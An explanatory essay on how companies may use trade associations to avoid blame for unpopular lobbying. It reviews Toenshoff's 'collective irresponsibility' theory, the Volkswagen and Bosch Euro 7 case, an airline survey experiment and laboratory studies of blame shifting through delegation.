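# How companies use trade associations to avoid blame for unpopular lobbying, and whether AI developers do

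## What does it mean to lobby behind an association?

A trade association represents an industry to government and is funded mainly by its member companies' dues. The American Petroleum Institute does this for oil and gas companies, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association for carmakers, and the US Chamber of Commerce for businesses of nearly every kind. Joining one is an ordinary part of what scholars call corporate political activity, which covers anything a company does to influence government, including lobbying and donations. Members share the cost of lobbyists and gain a representative that can claim to speak for a whole sector. But when an association opposes a law that most people like, news reports name the association, and readers cannot easily tell which members wanted it to oppose the law.

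Critics of corporate lobbying suspect that some companies avoid blame for opposing popular laws by keeping quiet and leaving the fight to their trade associations. The same suspicion now extends to the companies that train the most capable AI models, whose associations lobby on AI safety laws. Whether the suspicion is fair depends partly on what happens inside associations, which outsiders rarely see.

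### Who pays and who decides

Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, compiled tax filings, bylaws and personnel records for American business associations. Of the roughly 1,000 associations whose dues they could check, 87% charged some members more than others. In the median association, the top rate was nearly four times the lowest, and richer associations had steeper dues scales. Small firms often join for services such as insurance and consulting, while large firms are more likely to join for political reasons.

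An association's policy staff usually draft a position, a committee of the members' own government-affairs people amends it, and the board settles whatever is contentious. The formal voting rules are often democratic. Egerod and colleagues asked the US tax authority for the governing documents of 328 associations and received them for 112. Roughly three quarters of those associations gave every regular member an equal vote, a tenth tied votes to money or size, and 6% gave no vote to members who were not on the board. These shares are rough because the missing records were not missing at random. The US Chamber's model bylaws for local chambers offer either one vote per member or votes in proportion to a member's investment, up to ten.

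Equal votes do not give members equal influence, though. Among publicly traded companies, those with a seat on an association's board were typically more than eight times larger by assets than others in their industry, and 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own. After a company that lobbies joined its board, an association became more likely to lobby, mainly where the same companies kept their seats year after year. This finding covers only whether an association lobbies, not whose view it then adopts.

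In *Collective irresponsibility*, the political scientist Toenshoff (2025) draws on interviews with association representatives and treats an association's position as an average of what its members want, weighted by the time and effort each puts into shaping it. Few companies, if any, are big enough to dictate the result, but a member that cares a great deal about a bill can still pull the position towards its own. A member that sends nobody to the meetings may end up helping to fund lobbying for a view it never considered.

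Before the 2015 Paris climate summit, Metzger and Moss pointed out in *Who Is Speaking on Climate Policy for Your Company?* that a large global company can belong to many hundreds of associations, with different employees representing it in each. Some contradictions between a company and its associations are therefore accidental. Metzger and Moss allowed that others may be intentional, where it suits a company to look supportive while it delays action in practice.

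Holding a senior position in an association does not guarantee control over it either. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, then one of the most important American financial associations, restricted membership to large banks and two payment networks. The change forced out 37 firms, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was the Roundtable's chairman-elect.

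### What an association does with a position

Once it has a position, an association can write to legislators, testify at hearings, comment on draft rules, meet officials, buy advertising or sue. A big campaign uses several of these at once. When the US Chamber backed the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which gave the president more power to negotiate lower tariffs, the Chamber's Foreign Commerce Department worked on nothing else that year. Its staff exchanged political intelligence with the White House and the union federation AFL-CIO, and supplied reports that addressed the concerns of particular members of Congress.

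Brulle and Downie (2022) examined the 2008 to 2018 tax filings of just under 90 US associations that were active on climate change, across nine sectors of the economy. Over that period the associations took in $25.6 billion and spent about $3.4 billion of it, or 13%, on political activity. Lobbying, which most research concentrates on, came to $729 million. Advertising and promotion came to $2.16 billion, nearly two thirds of the political spending, and oil and gas associations alone accounted for more than $1 billion of that. The associations also spent $394 million on grants to other organisations and $105 million on political contributions.

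The $3.4 billion covers everything these associations did in politics over the period, not just opposition to climate laws, because the tax form does not separate spending by issue. It includes $74.5 million from renewable-energy associations, which mostly wanted climate policy. The sample consists of associations already known for political work. In the much broader set that Egerod and colleagues studied, fewer than half had ever appeared in the federal lobbying register.

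Talking Points Memo's *Research Finds Big Oil's Trade Group Allies Outspent Clean Energy* also reports that fossil fuel companies still spend more on politics than their associations do, so even in this industry companies have not delegated all their political work. Zinnbauer's *Delegated Irresponsibility?* nevertheless ranks business associations as the most influential corporate political agents in many policy areas, including at EU level. Both can be true because influence is not proportional to spending. The spending data do show that associations put most of their political money into the activity the public is most likely to notice, which they run under their own names.

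### Buffering, attributability and deniability

Reputational buffering, or shielding, means leaving an unpopular position to an association so that the public does not blame the company's own brand for it. Shielding depends on this motive, so a company that stays quiet because it has no view, or because it lost the argument in committee, is not shielding, even if it escapes blame just as completely.

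Buffering depends on low attributability. Attributability is how easily an outsider can tie a lobbying position to one particular company. A letter on company letterhead is fully attributable, while one from an association with two hundred members is hardly attributable at all because, as Toenshoff puts it, associations tend to be black boxes for outside observers. Deniability is a company's ability to say, without being shown wrong, that the association's position is not its own. A company can have deniability even when outsiders can narrow a position down to a few companies. If an association has only three members, outsiders will suspect all three, yet each can still deny having wanted the position as long as the minutes stay private.

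Companies can also become easier to link to a position after their association has taken it. Associations often guard their membership lists, which makes their members harder to identify, but an offensive enough position gives reporters a reason to find out who they are. In November 2025 the German association Die Familienunternehmer (The Family Entrepreneurs) announced that it would end its practice of not inviting politicians from the far-right party AfD to its events. According to The Good Lobby, a campaign group, major media outlets then began investigating which companies belonged to the association.

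*Corporate Political Power* (Shanor, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) found that as a company's reputation worsens, it shifts from donating to candidates through its political action committee, which leaves a public record of who received the money, towards less traceable activities such as lobbying, where outsiders cannot see which politicians it approached. The paper's explanation is that politicians refuse or return open donations from disreputable companies, because a visible link would hurt them. The reputation at risk in that account is largely the politician's, so the finding is not direct evidence of buffering.

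### What shielding is not

With shielding, the public can see the lobbying but not which company is behind it. Commentators often conflate this with two other kinds of conduct. One is secret lobbying, where the public does not learn that any lobbying took place. American disclosure rules allow plenty of it. "We don’t even know which individual members of Congress they meet with," Werner said in UT Austin News' *Study Shines Light on Why Companies Use a Variety of Dark Money*. The other is open self-contradiction, as when a company praises climate action in its annual report and then sends its own executive to testify against a carbon tax. That may be hypocrisy, but the company's name is on the testimony, so anyone who objects knows whom to blame.

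The confusion matters in practice because a record of dues doesn't show whether a company is getting what it wants without its name attached or helping to pay for something it may not want. The Center for Political Accountability, a US group that presses companies to disclose their political spending, warns in its primer *Corporate Political Activity* (2026) that companies may use trade associations and other third parties to hide contributions. It also warns that a company loses all control of its money once the money reaches such a group.

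In *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness*, Jia, Markus and Werner (2023) model when law-abiding firms benefit from concealing their political activity, and distinguish two ways of doing so. Organisational concealment means acting through another body, for example by having a think tank lobby on the company's behalf. Informational concealment means obscuring the facts, for example by manipulating public information to hide the lobbying. Shielding through an association is organisational by this definition. The association's letter, its author and its arguments may all be public, and only the wishes of individual members stay hidden.

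A company can also hide behind a front group, a less respectable option in which the group poses as an independent voice while the company secretly pays for it. An association, by contrast, has real members and lobbies under its own public name. In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell analyse a milder arrangement than the front group, in which a firm covertly subsidises a group that already shares its views so that it lobbies when it normally would not.

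Covert donations also hide the source of the money, and there is some evidence about why firms make them. *Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) used three unexpected leaks and concluded that firms give covertly to avoid reputational damage, retaliation from political opponents and conflict with their own stated positions. It is less clear whether this finding applies to associations, because working through one is fairly respectable. In *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, Blumberg recommends it as an alternative to covert giving, arguing that people see it as more above board.

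### What a claim of shielding has to show

Someone who accuses a company of shielding is making four claims: that the position is unpopular with people whose opinion the company has reason to care about, that the company itself supports the position, that it chose to let the association speak when it could have spoken for itself, and that reputation was a reason for that choice.

A case from Toenshoff shows that the evidence can be stronger for some of the four than for others. In 2020 the EU began debating "Euro 7", stricter limits on exhaust emissions from cars. The European and German carmakers' associations lobbied to soften the limits. Volkswagen, a member of both, made no public statement for or against them. Toenshoff interprets this as shielding.

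The position was plausibly unpopular, since it meant resisting cleaner air and Volkswagen already had an emissions scandal behind it. A poll on the proposal itself would be stronger evidence. Because Volkswagen was silent, there is no direct statement from the company that it wanted softer rules. It is still reasonable to infer that it did, because stricter limits would have forced it to invest in new technology for combustion engines, and carmakers had no significant disagreement on the subject.

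The evidence that Volkswagen had a choice is much stronger. It employed more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch, a car-parts maker that lobbied on Euro 7 in its own name. A year later, when the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines and Volkswagen could take a greener line, it spoke in its own name too. Its quiet in 2020 therefore looks like strategic silence, which means choosing to take no public position on an issue while one's association lobbies on it.

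The motive is the hardest part to establish. Toenshoff points out that Volkswagen sells to ordinary drivers and has public shareholders, while Bosch belongs to a foundation and a family, and its parts business does not sell directly to retail customers. Volkswagen therefore had more to lose from a backlash, which is consistent with a wish to avoid blame. But the two companies also differ in other ways. After the emissions scandal, Volkswagen may have judged that officials in Brussels would listen more readily to an association than to the company itself.

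## Why would a company let its association speak?

Most research on whether companies lobby alone or together deals with resources, control over the details of a law, and how much an industry agrees. These factors don't explain Volkswagen's behavior in 2020 well, since it had plenty of lobbyists and no real quarrel with other carmakers about Euro 7. Toenshoff adds reputation as a factor. Her theory of "collective irresponsibility" is that a large company with customers to lose will take popular positions in its own name and leave unpopular ones to its associations.

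### How an association dilutes blame

The theory starts from the idea that a company's lobbying shows people what it wants and hints at how ready it is for new rules. A carmaker that fights an emissions limit, for example, is probably some way from meeting it. Few customers read consultation responses, but journalists and campaign groups do. The European Commission publishes the comments it gets on draft laws, and freedom of information requests can turn up notes of private meetings. In a 2021 survey that Toenshoff cites, 28% of Americans said they had punished companies with a poor climate record by not buying their products. The true figure is probably lower, because it is easier to claim this than to do it, but it is still enough to worry people whose job is to protect a brand.

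When a trade association lobbies, outsiders can't see which members pushed for its position, so a letter from the association is weak evidence of what any one company asked for. If outsiders blame the whole membership, each company bears only part of the blame.

Even if the public fully blames every member for an association's lobbying, no member looks worse than its competitors, so customers have no reason to switch from one to another. A customer who is angry with one airline can easily book with another, but a customer who is angry with the airlines' association would have to take the train or stay at home. Toenshoff tested this part of the argument with a survey experiment about airlines.

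Toenshoff argues that associations can take the blame for unpopular lobbying because they are funded mostly by members' dues. They have no products for the public to boycott, so their members' opinion is the one that counts. If enough members like having someone else make the unpopular argument, a reputation for making it forcefully helps an association keep them.

That answer is mostly right, but it depends on members escaping most of the blame. They did not escape it when Die Familienunternehmer, a German association, ended its practice of not inviting AfD politicians. *How poor governance and opacity in business associations can blindside member companies* (Zinnbauer, 2025) reports that established companies had to answer for a political stance they had known nothing about. Members in that position can complain or resign, so an association has some reason to worry about public anger, even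 though the public does not pay its dues.

Toenshoff also offers anonymity as a possible explanation for why large companies pay for associations at all. If an association wins a lower tax for an industry, every company in it benefits, including those that never joined. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that interest groups therefore have to offer members something extra, which Toenshoff calls a side-payment. Toenshoff suggests that anonymity may be the only side-payment large members need. This seems right for a company that wants to influence the association's position. But a company that would be happy with whatever the association says can stay outside, pay nothing and attract even less blame.

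### Four options, in a united industry and a divided one

A large company facing a new bill can stay out of the debate, or it can lobby alone, try to influence its association from inside, or do both. The association is a realistic substitute for the company's own lobbying because it often has the same technical and legal expertise that makes a big company's lobbyists useful to legislators.

The choice is simplest when the industry agrees, because the association will put forward the shared view anyway and each company only has to decide whether to support it publicly as well. Doing so may improve the chances of success, but a company exposed to public pressure does better to leave an unpopular view to the association. It will want to speak up for a popular one, because nobody gives it credit for a position that carries only the association's name.

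When an industry is divided, a company on the popular side has good reason to lobby in its own name. It may also argue its case inside the association, either to win the association over or to stop it campaigning effectively for the other side. Outsiders cannot see those arguments, so the company gets no credit for them. Whether they are worth the effort depends on how easily the association can be persuaded and how much legislators listen to it.

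A company on the unpopular side needs the association more, because lobbying on its own would hurt it more. Toenshoff therefore expects it to use more of its political capital within the association. The two sides may then block each other and leave the association with no strong position, or the popular side may not bother to fight, letting the unpopular side win. Over many bills, associations should take the less popular of their industries' positions more often than they would if they simply averaged their members' views.

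Carmakers split this way over the EU's plan to end sales of new combustion-engine cars by 2035. Volkswagen, Ford and Volvo, which were more prepared than others to switch to electric cars, supported the plan, while powerful car associations lobbied against it. Similarly, in 2024 the association Airlines 4 Europe wanted weaker monitoring of aviation's non-CO2 climate effects, but two of its members, Ryanair and Easyjet, argued for comprehensive monitoring.

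Volkswagen stayed silent on Euro 7 but supported the engine phase-out only a year later. Toenshoff treats this contrast as evidence for her theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a company with no interest in its public image would have had to speak for itself in Volkswagen's position. Volkswagen had a commercial reason to want the phase-out, since it had set ambitious targets for electric vehicles, and nobody else was going to make its case, since its associations opposed the phase-out.

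The divided case also affects how to interpret a member-association gap, the difference between a company's stated position and its association's. Toenshoff's argument assumes that a company's public position matches what it wants. If so, a company that openly contradicts its association is not hiding its view, but silent members may be hiding theirs. Instead of staying silent, a company could also deceive the public by taking the popular position openly and pushing for the opposite in committee. A gap between the two public positions cannot distinguish this from honest disagreement.

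### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to follow. Say a company values each way of lobbying like this:

net value = (change in chance of success × policy gain) − (attributability × reputation cost)

The company would gain $100 million if the policy went its way. If it lobbies alone, the chance of that rises by 4 percentage points. If it lobbies through the association, the chance rises by 3, because the association's position is a compromise. Being fully blamed would cost the company $10 million in reputational damage. Attributability here is the share of that damage that reaches the company, which is 0.3 if it acts alone and 0.05 if the association speaks.

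| Effect of the position on the company's reputation | Acting alone | Through the association |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular: $10m cost | $4m − $3m = **$1m** | $3m − $0.5m = **$2.5m** |
| Neutral: no effect | **$4m** | **$3m** |
| Popular: $10m benefit | $4m + $3m = **$7m** | $3m + $0.5m = **$3.5m** |

The association is the less effective lobbyist in every row, and the company prefers it only when the position is unpopular. Even then, the company would do better alone if full blame cost it less than $4 million or if the policy were worth more than $250 million. In either case, the extra percentage point of success would outweigh the extra blame. A company may therefore speak openly for an unpopular position when enough money is at stake, so an investigator can't conclude from its openness that it has no reputation to protect.

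The association's advantage also shrinks if outsiders find out who its members are and what they wanted. If attributability were 0.2 instead of 0.05, acting through the association would be worth $1 million, the same as acting alone.

In a united industry, the other members may lobby just as hard without the company's help, so it would get the association's 3 points without doing anything. Suppose lobbying in its own name as well would raise the total to 5 points and attributability to 0.3. With the unpopular position, the company would gain $2 million in policy but lose $2.5 million in reputation, so it should stay silent. With the popular one, it would gain in both policy and reputation.

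The formula simplifies Toenshoff's theory by assuming that full blame does a company the same harm whether the company or its association speaks. In her account, the harm is smaller when the association speaks, because customers cannot punish the association by switching to a rival company. The example therefore probably understates what an association is worth to a company in a competitive consumer market. It also leaves out the cost of the lobbying itself.

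### Where the theory should and should not apply

Toenshoff limits the theory to large companies. A small company usually cannot afford to lobby alone and has little chance of influencing its association, so it has no real choice. Journalists and boycott organisers are also less likely to notice it.

The company must also have a reason to fear blame. Toenshoff concentrates on consumer-facing companies, which sell under their own names to retail customers. Those customers are a threat only if they can switch to a competitor. A water company with a local monopoly can openly oppose a popular law because its customers can't buy water from anyone else. A company that sells components to manufacturers is safer than one that sells finished goods, since most people don't know whose components they are buying. Investors and employees could exert similar pressure, and Toenshoff thinks they probably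 do, but her tests cover only consumers.

Finally, enough people have to care about the issue for news of the lobbying to change what they think of a company. Climate policy meets that condition in much of Europe. Toenshoff expects labour rights and data protection to work the same way but leaves it to others to check. Most lobbying concerns matters the public never hears about, such as customs codes or technical standards. A company that leaves that lobbying to its association probably has a reason other than avoiding blame.

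These limits make the theory testable, because companies exposed to consumers should behave differently from companies that are not. Toenshoff finds such a difference in her analysis of climate positions, and she applies the same idea when she compares Volkswagen and Bosch.

### Volkswagen and Bosch, and what Volkswagen did next

Both Bosch and the carmakers objected to the cost of stricter limits. Bosch's own association, which represents car-parts makers, took much the same position as Bosch, so Bosch was speaking in support of a united association. By Toenshoff's reasoning, a company with few retail customers to offend risks little by doing that.

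The carmakers' objections came from their associations. *Fundamental considerations relating to “Euro 7/VII”*, a position paper from the German association, the VDA, argued that existing rules were already working, because the number of measuring stations recording pollution above the legal limits had fallen by around half in 2019. Bosch was more visible than the carmakers. A paper that the Bundestag (2021) printed in January of that year named Bosch's chief executive, Volkmar Denner, as an example of criticism from the industry.

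But Volkswagen did not stay silent. While the Commission was still considering its options, Thomas Schäfer, then the head of Volkswagen's Skoda brand, publicly warned about the stricter ones, as McIlroy reported in *The sub-£20k new car could vanish under Euro 7 eco rules*. By the time the Commission published its proposal in November 2022, Schäfer was running the Volkswagen brand. He said in Autocar's *Volkswagen Polo faces axe as Euro 7 rules drive price up* (2022) that the rules could add as much as €5,000 to the cost of a small car. The next year he told Autocar that he had raised the cost with the Commission in person. Volkswagen also wrote its own position paper, which according to AutoUA asked for a delay of about a year, until autumn 2026.

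This fits the theory poorly, because Volkswagen attacked the proposal in its own name even though it still sold to ordinary drivers in 2022 and its emissions scandal had not gone away. The reason may be that the stakes had become clearer. A company might leave a vague early consultation to its association, then speak up once it can see which of its models a law would make unprofitable.

Schäfer also chose an argument that customers might like. He talked about the price of a Polo, and hardly anyone wants small cars to become unaffordable. If Volkswagen could present its opposition to Euro 7 as a defence of cheap cars, that opposition was no longer clearly unpopular, and speaking openly would be consistent with Toenshoff's theory. But the same argument was available in 2020. An investigator who can reclassify a position as popular whenever a company defends it openly will never find a case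 that counts against the theory. Investigators can avoid this problem by measuring public opinion on the proposal before looking at who spoke.

By then much of the industry was also complaining loudly, so Volkswagen stood out less than it would have in 2020. Under this explanation, many companies can spread the blame by speaking at once, without an association.

Bosch's side of the comparison is also weak, because few people would boycott a company over the position Bosch registered. In its Bundestag Lobbyregister entry, *Durchführung der EU-Verordnung Euro 7* (2024), Bosch supports a Euro 7 standard that makes a decisive contribution to air quality, provided it is technically and economically feasible. Volkswagen's entry from the same month, *Nachgelagerte Euro 7 Gesetzgebung schnell und eindeutig umsetzen* (2024), is equally mild and asks for quick clarity on the detailed rules. Both entries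 date from after the EU had adopted the law, when there was less to fight over, but they show how easily a company can word a position so that putting its name to it does little harm.

Volkswagen's behaviour in 2020 therefore fits the theory, while its behaviour from 2021 onwards fits only with extra assumptions.

### Hiding political activity more generally

Toenshoff asks when a company will use an association. Jia and colleagues ask more broadly when a law-abiding company will hide its political activity, whether by speaking through another organisation or in some other way. In an early version of their model, they fix the amount of political activity a company undertakes on an issue and let it choose only how much to conceal. The company conceals more when doing so raises its expected return. In the published version, they add the politicians the company deals with and work out which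 of them it is most likely to approach covertly.

*What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes the main predictions about when companies will hide their political spending. Companies are expected to hide more when concealment is easy or getting caught would do them little harm, and on issues where they would get most of the benefits or bear most of the costs themselves. They are also expected to try harder to hide spending on a lawmaker whose support is difficult to win.

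These predictions don't come from data on hidden lobbying, which is scarce. In The Daily Texan's *Study from UT researcher theorizes why companies conceal political activity* (2023), Werner said the aim was to help other researchers investigate whether the predictions are true, much as investigative reporters would.

Associations fit the first prediction very well. A large company usually belongs to the relevant one already, so it can speak through it without creating a new organisation or making secret payments. Shanor and colleagues note that American rules do not require associations to report their members. If a journalist discovers that a company is a member, the company can reply that it does not agree with its association about everything, which is true of nearly all association members.

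The prediction about lawmakers applies less directly to trade associations, since it concerns hiding a company's link to a particular politician. An association can still help, because a senator whose voters dislike a company may find it easier to defend meeting with the industry's representatives than with the company.

The prediction about who benefits fits associations less well. A company that wants something only for itself will struggle to present it as good for the public, so it plausibly has more to lose from exposure. But an association is a bad place to pursue a private advantage. The other members have little reason to lobby for one company's exemption, and some compete with that company. Even if they agreed to ask for it, the exemption would reveal who wanted it. Toenshoff, by contrast, expects shielding to work best when the whole industry wants the same thing.

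The two theories are compatible if companies hide different kinds of lobbying in different ways. A company that wants a private favour could donate covertly or fund a supposed citizens' group, without involving its competitors. It can use the association to oppose a law that would burden the whole industry. If companies do this, an association's position on a broad law is weak evidence about Jia and colleagues' prediction, which is mostly about lobbying that associations do not do.

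Some laws fall between these two cases because they apply to a whole industry but cost one or two companies far more than the rest. Those companies have good reason to work hardest on their association's position, and the others, who mildly agree, have no reason to stop them. Both theories would predict concealment here, and an association could provide it. But it would hide those companies less well if everyone knew which ones had the most to lose, because outsiders could then guess who had pushed for the position without seeing the minutes.

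Shanor and colleagues doubt that associations are central to American companies' political work. They accept that a company with a poor reputation might use its association to make its lobbying harder to trace. But companies do most of their political work individually, most industry associations do not focus on politics, and competitors have trouble agreeing on a common position. A company that works through a third party also gives up some control. Companies do not always want anonymity either, because open ties to politicians can benefit them. One study they cite found that investors bid up the shares of companies that supported congressional candidates through political action committees.

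These are good reasons to think that shielding makes up a small part of corporate lobbying overall. They matter less for a prominent bill that most of an industry opposes and most of the public supports, where rivals can agree and the association is already active. Shanor and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers cannot observe a shift towards collective lobbying. If a company did move its opposition to a bill into an association, records of individual companies' activity would show only that it had gone quiet.

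## Do people blame a company less when its association does the lobbying?

Leaving an unpopular position to an association protects a company only if people react less to the association's lobbying than they would to the company's own. Toenshoff tested this on airline customers. Economists and psychologists had already studied the more general question of whether people escape blame when someone else does the harm for them, using laboratory experiments. Two leaks also gave researchers some evidence of how stock market investors respond to news of a company's hidden political ties.

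### Two airlines, an association and a train

Toenshoff surveyed 992 people in Germany, 895 in the Netherlands, 882 in France and 869 in Italy, using quotas for gender, age, region and income to make each sample resemble the country's population. She registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to search for favourable results afterwards.

All respondents first read that flying emits a lot of CO2 and that the EU was considering a tax on jet fuel and a stricter emissions trading system, which limits how much CO2 airlines may emit. The control group read nothing else. The other respondents also read how one or more of three actors had lobbied on these measures: a "brown" airline that opposed them, a "green" airline that supported them, and the association Airlines for Europe, which opposed them. Toenshoff used every combination of the three, which made eight groups including the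 control group. She made the control and association-only groups each twice as large as any other group because the comparison between those two mattered most.

Airlines for Europe is a real association. Respondents learned that the airlines were real companies too, but saw them only as "Airline A" and "Airline B". The study randomized which one was the brown airline.

Respondents then imagined booking a holiday in another European country and made six choices. In four, they chose between the two airlines, once at the same price and three times with the brown airline cheaper, by €4, €8 or €30. Switching from jet fuel to sustainable fuel would add roughly €30 per passenger to the cost of a flight from Berlin to London. In the other two, they chose between one of the airlines and a train, which cost the same but took longer and involved a change. They also rated how attractive each option was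 and said whether they would fly less in future.

The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points for the choices and in points on a 0-to-10 scale for the ratings. A dagger marks differences small enough to be due to chance.

| Lobbying that respondents read about | Chose green airline over brown | Chose brown airline over train | Attractiveness of brown airline's flights |
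|---|---|---|---|
| Brown airline only | +28.0 | −8.4 | −1.2 |
| Green airline only | +28.2 | −8.1 | −1.1 |
| Both airlines | +38.4 | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Association only | +1.9† | −2.1† | −0.6 |
| Association and brown airline | +20.8 | −3.5† | −1.2 |
| Association and green airline | +29.9 | −1.7† | −0.9 |
| All three | +36.1 | −8.8 | −1.3 |

When people learned that the brown airline had opposed the measures, the share choosing its rival rose by 28 percentage points. When they learned about both airlines' lobbying, it rose by more than 38. These are very large effects for a few lines of text, although the 28 points depend partly on the prices Toenshoff picked. At equal prices, the green airline's share rose by only 14 points, from 50% to 64%. When the green airline cost more, few people in the control group chose it, so its share had much more room to rise. It went from 10% to 49% when the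 green airline cost €4 more, and from under 7% to 30% when it cost €30 more.

Over a third of respondents therefore still picked the brown airline at the same price, right after reading what it had lobbied for. Some presumably agreed with the lobbying. Among people who rated their worry about climate change at 5 out of 10 or lower, it shifted choices by only 11 percentage points, compared with 32 among the more worried. Others had not taken in the text. Only 58% of the sample correctly answered questions about it, and their choices shifted by 35 percentage points.

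### What the association absorbed

News of the association's lobbying alone left the choice between the two airlines almost unchanged. People are most likely to quote this result from the experiment, but the design nearly guaranteed it. The text for this group didn't mention what either airline wanted, and only Toenshoff knew which one carried the "brown" label, so respondents could compare the airlines only on price. Newspaper readers are in a similar position when an association opposes a law, but the result shows only that customers can't tell members apart when they have no information about them.

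The choice between flying and taking the train is more informative, because respondents angry at the whole industry could choose the train. Toenshoff found no significant effect of association lobbying on that choice, or on willingness to fly less in future, even among the respondents most worried about climate change. She concludes that customers do not leave an industry because of its association's lobbying.

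That is probably roughly right, but the data are also consistent with a small effect. After reading about the association, respondents were 2.1 points less likely to choose one airline over the train and 3.9 points less likely to choose the other. The labels meant nothing in this group, so both numbers estimate the same effect, and their average is a loss of about 3 points. Each has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the experiment can't rule out a loss to the train nearly as large as the 8 points the brown airline lost for its own lobbying.

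Most of the apparent loss comes from Italy, where each airline lost more than 9 points against the train when the association did the lobbying. In the other three countries the differences were close to zero. The Italian result may be due to chance, since one odd result is likely among four countries and several outcomes. Italians who read about the association also became less willing to cut down on flying, though angry customers should become more willing.

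The ratings show more clearly that the airlines still received some blame. Association lobbying lowered the attractiveness of the two airlines' flights by 0.6 and 0.5 points, about half the 1.2 points that the brown airline lost when it lobbied alone. Around 72% of the respondents in this group guessed that each airline belonged to the association, and most respondents thought such associations speak for most but not all of their members. Respondents held the lobbying against both airlines about equally, so neither gained an advantage over the other.

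An airline can get some of this benefit even if it lobbies openly. When respondents read that the association and the brown airline had both opposed the measures, the share choosing the brown airline over its rival fell by 21 points, compared with 28 when it was the only opponent they read about. Toenshoff attributes the difference to respondents assuming that the green airline was also a member and shared the association's view. A company that lobbies openly may therefore still prefer that its association does so too.

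### When a competitor speaks up

The association protected the brown airline from blame much less when the industry was visibly divided. Once respondents knew that the green airline supported the measures, the brown airline lost 30 points if only the association opposed them and 36 to 38 points if the brown airline opposed them itself. Leaving the opposition to the association therefore reduced the loss by between 6 and 8.5 points, compared with about 26 when the industry was united.

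The second row of the table shows that silence protected an airline in this experiment only if its competitor was silent too. Respondents in that group read only that the green airline had supported the measures and that there was no further information about the other airline. The silent airline lost as many choices as it did in the group that read it had opposed the measures. Respondents also found its flights less attractive, although they had learned nothing bad about it.

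Toenshoff gives three reasons why a company might still prefer the association in a divided industry. First, even there, the brown airline lost fewer choices to its rival when only the association opposed the measures. Second, a company can't be sure that a competitor will speak up, so staying silent is safer. Third, real markets usually have more than two companies. In the experiment, rewarding one airline meant punishing the other, but customers with more options might distinguish between companies that stayed silent and those that openly fought the law. The third reason is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

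### How far the survey can be trusted

The respondents spent no money and chose seconds after reading about the lobbying. Toenshoff calls this the case most likely to produce a reaction and expects real effects to be smaller. The anonymous airline names probably also exaggerated the reaction, because people booking real flights weigh loyalty points, old grievances and a favourite airport against a news story they may have read months ago.

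These weaknesses matter less for the association result. It is easy to say in a survey that one would take the train, so if few people said so even there, few are likely to do it when buying a ticket. The experiment is therefore better evidence that customers tolerate association lobbying than of how badly they would punish a company. The exact number of points also depends on the setting. Someone choosing an AI system, for instance, rarely chooses between two products that differ only in their makers' politics.

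Customers also have to know about the lobbying to blame a company for it. Toenshoff searched ten British and Irish newspapers from 1989 to 2020 and found that their articles on climate lobbying named 710 companies and 148 associations. BP appeared 371 times, and the Confederation of British Industry, the most frequently mentioned association, 246 times. Customers could therefore find out, though most won't have read the articles. Companies seem to worry anyway. One association representative told Toenshoff that member companies were "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying.

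### Blame when everyone can see who delegated

Respondents in the survey did not know what either airline had asked its association to do. In the laboratory experiments on delegation, observers usually see who delegated a decision and to whom. If they still blame the delegator less, it can't be because they were unsure who delegated it.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. This result concerns what recipients received, so it does not settle whether observers blame the delegator less. It suggests that delegation makes people more selfish, perhaps because the delegator feels less responsible while the agent feels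 bound to carry out orders. Something similar could happen in a trade association if members regard a lobbying position as the staff's work while the staff believe they are doing what members want.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame in money. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a "dictator", a delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, worth three Swiss francs apiece, to be divided either fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and the delegate and 1 each for the receivers. The dictator could choose the division or hand the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. Afterwards one receiver, picked at random, could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

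Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, they lost 1.31 points and the delegate lost 3.96. Delegating reduced the dictators' punishment by more than two thirds, even though the receivers knew that the dictator could have chosen the fair division instead of delegating.

The same experiment provides evidence about motive, the hardest part of any shielding claim to establish. In a version where receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of dictators delegated, compared with 56% in the version where they could. The two versions differed only in the threat of punishment, so many dictators must have delegated to avoid it. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

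When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play ten rounds, receivers kept punishing mainly the delegate. Dictators learned to delegate more often, doing so 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher point out that some businesses openly sell the service of taking blame for others. One consultancy that supplied interim executives to troubled companies advertised that the permanent leadership could later take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Unlike an interim executive, an association stays in place and takes the blame repeatedly.

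### Does it help to see the intent?

A dictator who delegates might hope that the delegate will be fair. Bartling and Fischbacher ran a variant that makes this excuse harder to believe. The dictator could choose the fair division or delegate, but could no longer choose the unfair division directly. Anyone who wanted fairness could choose it themselves, so delegating looked like an attempt to get the unfair result. When the delegate then chose unfairly, receivers took 1.53 points from the dictator, compared with 1.31 in the main version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took fewer points from the delegate than in the main version, 2.85 instead of 3.96.

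In another variant, dictators could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. When it did, they lost 2.98 points, which was less than the 4.64 they lost for choosing that division themselves but far more than they lost when a person had chosen it for them. Delegation shifts more blame when there is someone else to blame, so an association, which has a president and a press office, is well suited to taking blame for its members.

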